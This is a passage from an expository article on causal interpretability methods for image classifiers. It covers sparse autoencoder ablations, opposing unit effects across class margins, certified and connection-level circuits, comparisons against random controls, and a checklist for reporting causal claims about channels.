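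Bal then tested whether sparse autoencoders separate such features. For each of the 22 features, Bal looked for a direction in the autoencoder that closely matched the model's own, and then ablated it. A close match is usually taken as a sign of success. In a well-trained autoencoder, ablating 2 of the 22 matches had no effect, because the autoencoder's feature was never active when the real one was present. In a poorly trained autoencoder, ablating 17 of the 22 had no effect for the same reason.

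Some of these failures occur when two features share one direction, with one stored as positive values and the other as negative values. A direction in the autoencoder then matches both if its sign is ignored. But the autoencoder's features can't have negative activations, so the matching autoencoder feature responds to only one of the two. When the other is present, the autoencoder feature is already at zero, and ablating it changes nothing. Adding or subtracting the same direction still controlled the model's output.

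An ablation effect of zero can mean that the autoencoder missed a feature the network uses. Checking that the feature is active on the relevant images before ablating it would reveal this. The evidence for this problem comes from a toy model, and there is little from real ones. In a published autoencoder for GPT-2, Bal found good matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the seven was inert.

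### The same units can help one output and hinder another

Even a clean intervention measures a channel's effect on only one output. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, demonstrated this in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Shu blended a faint natural texture into the background of bird photographs without changing any pixel of the bird. The edit shifted the network's class margins, which are differences between two class scores. Margin A was "American coot" minus "brambling", and margin B was "black swan" minus "ruffed grouse".

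Using separate images, Shu selected two groups of 384 hidden units from the 3,072 in one layer. Group A counteracted the edit's effect on margin A, and group B counteracted its effect on margin B. Shu then reduced each group's response to the edit by 10%:

new value = value on the original image + 0.9 × (value on the edited image − value on the original image)

The table shows how much this changed the size of the edit's effect, averaged over 264 new images. Values are in hundred-thousandths of a point of class score. A positive number means the background edit affected the margin more once the group was weaker.

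| Weakened group | Margin A | Margin B |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | +19.25 | −10.90 |
| Group B | −7.64 | +40.50 |

The signs follow from simple addition. Suppose the edit raises a margin by 5 points, with a group contributing −1 and everything else +6. Weakening the group by 10% raises the total to 5.1. If the group contributes +1 to another margin that also rises by 5, the same weakening lowers that total to 4.9. Shu read both margins from the same run of the network, so the two measurements differed only in the output.

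The positive figures confirm, on new images, the effects for which Shu had selected the groups. The negative figures are more informative, because each comes from the margin for which the group was not selected. All four figures are tiny averages. Only 97 of the 264 images showed both of group A's shifts, and 115 showed both of group B's. The experiment shows that a group's role can reverse between outputs, but not that such reversals often change a label. "These units suppress the background" is therefore an incomplete diagnosis for a repair, because strengthening group A would make the coot margin less sensitive to the background and the swan margin more sensitive.

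The result also depends on how units are grouped. In an earlier layer of the same network, Shu first tried groups of 384 units that were adjacent in the layer's list. Weakening the most promising group changed the edit's effect by only +0.46 on average over four margins. Weakening 384 units chosen by function from across the list changed it by +30.86. The order of the list has no meaning, so a researcher who tested only neighbouring units would have wrongly concluded that nothing in the layer counteracts the background.

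### Relative and absolute effects

Another of Shu's experiments shows how a ratio can give a false impression of robustness. Shu divided the 512 final channels of a ResNet-18, trained to recognise breeds of cats and dogs, into those with positive and those with negative weights for the predicted class. Let P and N be the changes in the class score that a background edit causes through each group. In simplified form, Shu measured

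cancellation ratio = (P + N)² / (P² + N²)

A ratio below 1 means that the two groups partly cancel each other. The average ratio for background edits fell from 0.906 on sharp photographs to 0.619 under the strongest blur, so the groups cancelled more. Even so, the network became more sensitive to the background. Its squared net response to the background rose from 0.00351 to 0.00559, while accuracy fell from 87.6% to 25.9%.

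This is possible because both groups can respond more strongly at once. If P is 2 and N is −1, the net effect is 1 and the ratio is 0.2. If P grows to 6 and N to −4, the ratio falls to 0.08 but the net effect doubles. The blur results show that a ratio should be reported with the raw score changes, and the same applies to the recovery fraction. They don't establish that the stronger background response caused the errors, since blur also destroys detail in the animal.

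### Would another search find the same channels?

Researchers often look beyond single channels for a circuit, a small part of the network that is supposed to carry out a behaviour such as recognising crocodiles. They search for it using a set of example images. If replacing a few of those images produces a different circuit, the result may depend more on the examples than on the network.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned stability into a mathematical guarantee. They start with 50 ImageNet photographs of a class and an existing search method, which ranks the channels in each layer and keeps the top fraction. Their procedure then has three steps:

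1. Make 1,000 random subsets of the photographs by deleting each photograph with probability 0.6, and run the search on every subset.
2. Keep a channel if the search selects it in more than 95% of subsets, allowing for sampling error, and reject it if the search leaves it out in more than 95%.
3. Leave out all remaining channels as undecided.

The decisions to keep or reject a channel can't change as long as the number of photographs that someone adds, deletes or replaces is at most

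r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

where τ is the required share of subsets and p the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one photograph. Larger guarantees need more data. With 1,000 photographs per class, the method can tolerate 59 changes and still find better circuits than the ordinary search.

When the team repeated the procedure 40 times per class with new random deletions, the circuits overlapped almost completely (average intersection over union 0.973). To test whether a circuit was sufficient, they zeroed all channels outside it at the end of each of the network's four stages and measured accuracy on images of the circuit's class. The table gives the best results for ResNet-101. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that other researchers selected because classifiers get them wrong.

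| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuit was also 52% smaller than the ordinary one. The accuracy gain depends on how the search ranks channels. The figures in the table come from ranking them by relevance. When the search ranked them by activation instead, accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 80% to 82%. In a vision transformer, the two kinds of circuit differed by at most about two points.

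The circuits' high accuracy calls for the same caution as Ahmad and colleagues' removal of distracting filters. Each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. The ImageNet results also come from the same photographs used in the search.

A more basic problem for studying errors is that the certified circuits mostly don't reproduce the network's mistakes, as an explanation of those mistakes would have to. The full network mislabels 93% of the ImageNet-A images, but the circuits label 94% correctly, so they aren't doing what the network does with those images.

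Stability also doesn't protect against a spurious cue that appears throughout the collection. Anani and colleagues show that their method leaves out some channels for hands and wrists from a circuit for digital watches, presumably because wrists appear in only some of the photographs. If every photograph of a crocodile included water, the search would select a water channel in every subset, and the procedure would certify it.

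In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits made of connections instead of units. In a vision transformer, a connection carries the output of one attention head or small network to a later one. The team paired each of 128 photographs of a class with a copy in which software had replaced the object with plausible background. One connection at a time, they replaced the value it carried with its value from the copy, and discarded the connection if the class score hardly changed.

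In a standard transformer trained on ImageNet, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the class. Circuits from the best competing method needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. The filled-in copies address the problem of unnatural replacement values well, but they limit what the search can find. Both versions have the same background, so the search drops connections that carry only background information. The team regards this as an advantage because the circuit then concerns the object. A developer looking for reliance on snow or water would need copies that keep the object intact and change the background.

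The circuits were less stable than their accuracy suggests. The team ran the search 20 times per class, each time on a different sample of 128 photographs. Two circuits for the same class typically had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, and 34.5% of the connections appeared in at least 90% of the runs. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.973 for certified circuits, whose repeated runs all used the same photographs. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy, because several overlapping circuits can do the same job. The search may add to the variation, since discarding one of two interchangeable connections early affects every later decision. A single run finds one circuit that works, so a connection's absence from it is weak evidence that the network doesn't use that connection.

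### Comparison with random sets of the same size

Any large enough disturbance will change a network's output, so the effect of intervening on chosen channels means little unless it is compared with the effect of intervening on an arbitrary set. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, made this comparison for both necessity and sufficiency. They used records of what each unit responds to, which they call "Manifestation Units", to pick eight filters for each class from the 224 in a small CIFAR-10 network. Every chosen filter responded more selectively to its class than to any other.

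The necessity test set the eight filters' channels to zero on images of the filters' class that the network had labelled correctly. The sufficiency test multiplied the eight channels by 30, 50 or 70 on images of other classes. A sufficiency trial succeeded if the label switched to the filters' class and the probability of that class rose by more than 0.1.

| Test | Chosen filters | Random filters |
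|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy when set to zero | 38.3 points | 3.6 points |
| Label switches when amplified | 76.3% | 6.7% |

The results for random filters, in the second column, make it unlikely that any eight filters would have produced the same effects. Without them, it would be plausible that losing any eight filters harms a small network, and that multiplying any eight channels by 50 disrupts its output.

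The sufficiency and necessity tests can mislead in different ways, so neither can replace the other. In a redundant network, many random sets of channels may be sufficient for a label although none is necessary. A filter for simple edges may be necessary for every class without being specific to any. Averages can also hide exceptions. For deer, the gap between chosen and random filters in the necessity test was only 4.7 points, compared with 34.7 on average. Chouman and colleagues suggest that the evidence for deer is spread more evenly across filters.

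The sufficiency test doesn't show that these filters alone can produce the label, because the rest of the network stayed switched on. The test also used values 30 to 70 times larger than normal, which are further from anything an image produces than zero is. The random filters may have been at a disadvantage too, because multiplying an inactive channel by 50 leaves it inactive. A fairer control would use random filters that are as active as the chosen ones on the same images. Shu used a similar control, matching random groups of units for the strength of their influence. In the layer that contains groups A and B, weakening the functionally chosen units increased the background edit's effect by 22.23 on average over four margins, while weakening the matched random units reduced it by 11.13.

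Suppressing random parts of a model sometimes reproduces much of an intervention's effect. Żukowska and colleagues tested a version of CLIP that picks captions for photographs, with weapon words inserted into some of the captions. The model chose a manipulated caption for 11.68% of harmless images. Suppressing the circuits for three kinds of gun lowered this to between 4.9% and 5.7%, but suppressing equally many random connections lowered it to about 9%. Roughly two fifths of the improvement was therefore not specific to the gun circuits. Similarly, in the language-model study that compared zero and mean ablation, mean ablation of the selected units lowered the models' performance by 7.88% on average, while mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.82%.

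### What a causal claim should report

A statement such as "channel 812 makes the network confuse ridgebacks with vizslas" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. At a minimum, the report should give:

- the network, the layer and the channels, how the researchers chose them, and results on images that played no part in the choice;
- the replacement value, the images it came from, and the result with at least one other value;
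- the direction of the test: removing the channel, restoring its clean values in a failing run, or inserting its failing values into a clean run;
- the output measured, with the change in each class score as well as any ratio;
- the same measurement for many random sets of channels of equal size, from the same layer and with similar activity, including the best of them;
- the effect on other classes and on images that the network originally labelled correctly;
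- the number of images and how much the effect varied between them;
- for channels before the last layer, whether later channels changed in response.

Part of such a report, with invented numbers, might read: "On 200 new photographs of ridgebacks that the network had labelled 'vizsla', setting channel 812 to its values in a copy of each photograph with a collar added raised the 'ridgeback' score by 1.9 points and left the 'vizsla' score unchanged. This corrected 61 labels, compared with 9 for the best of 100 equally active channels from the same layer."
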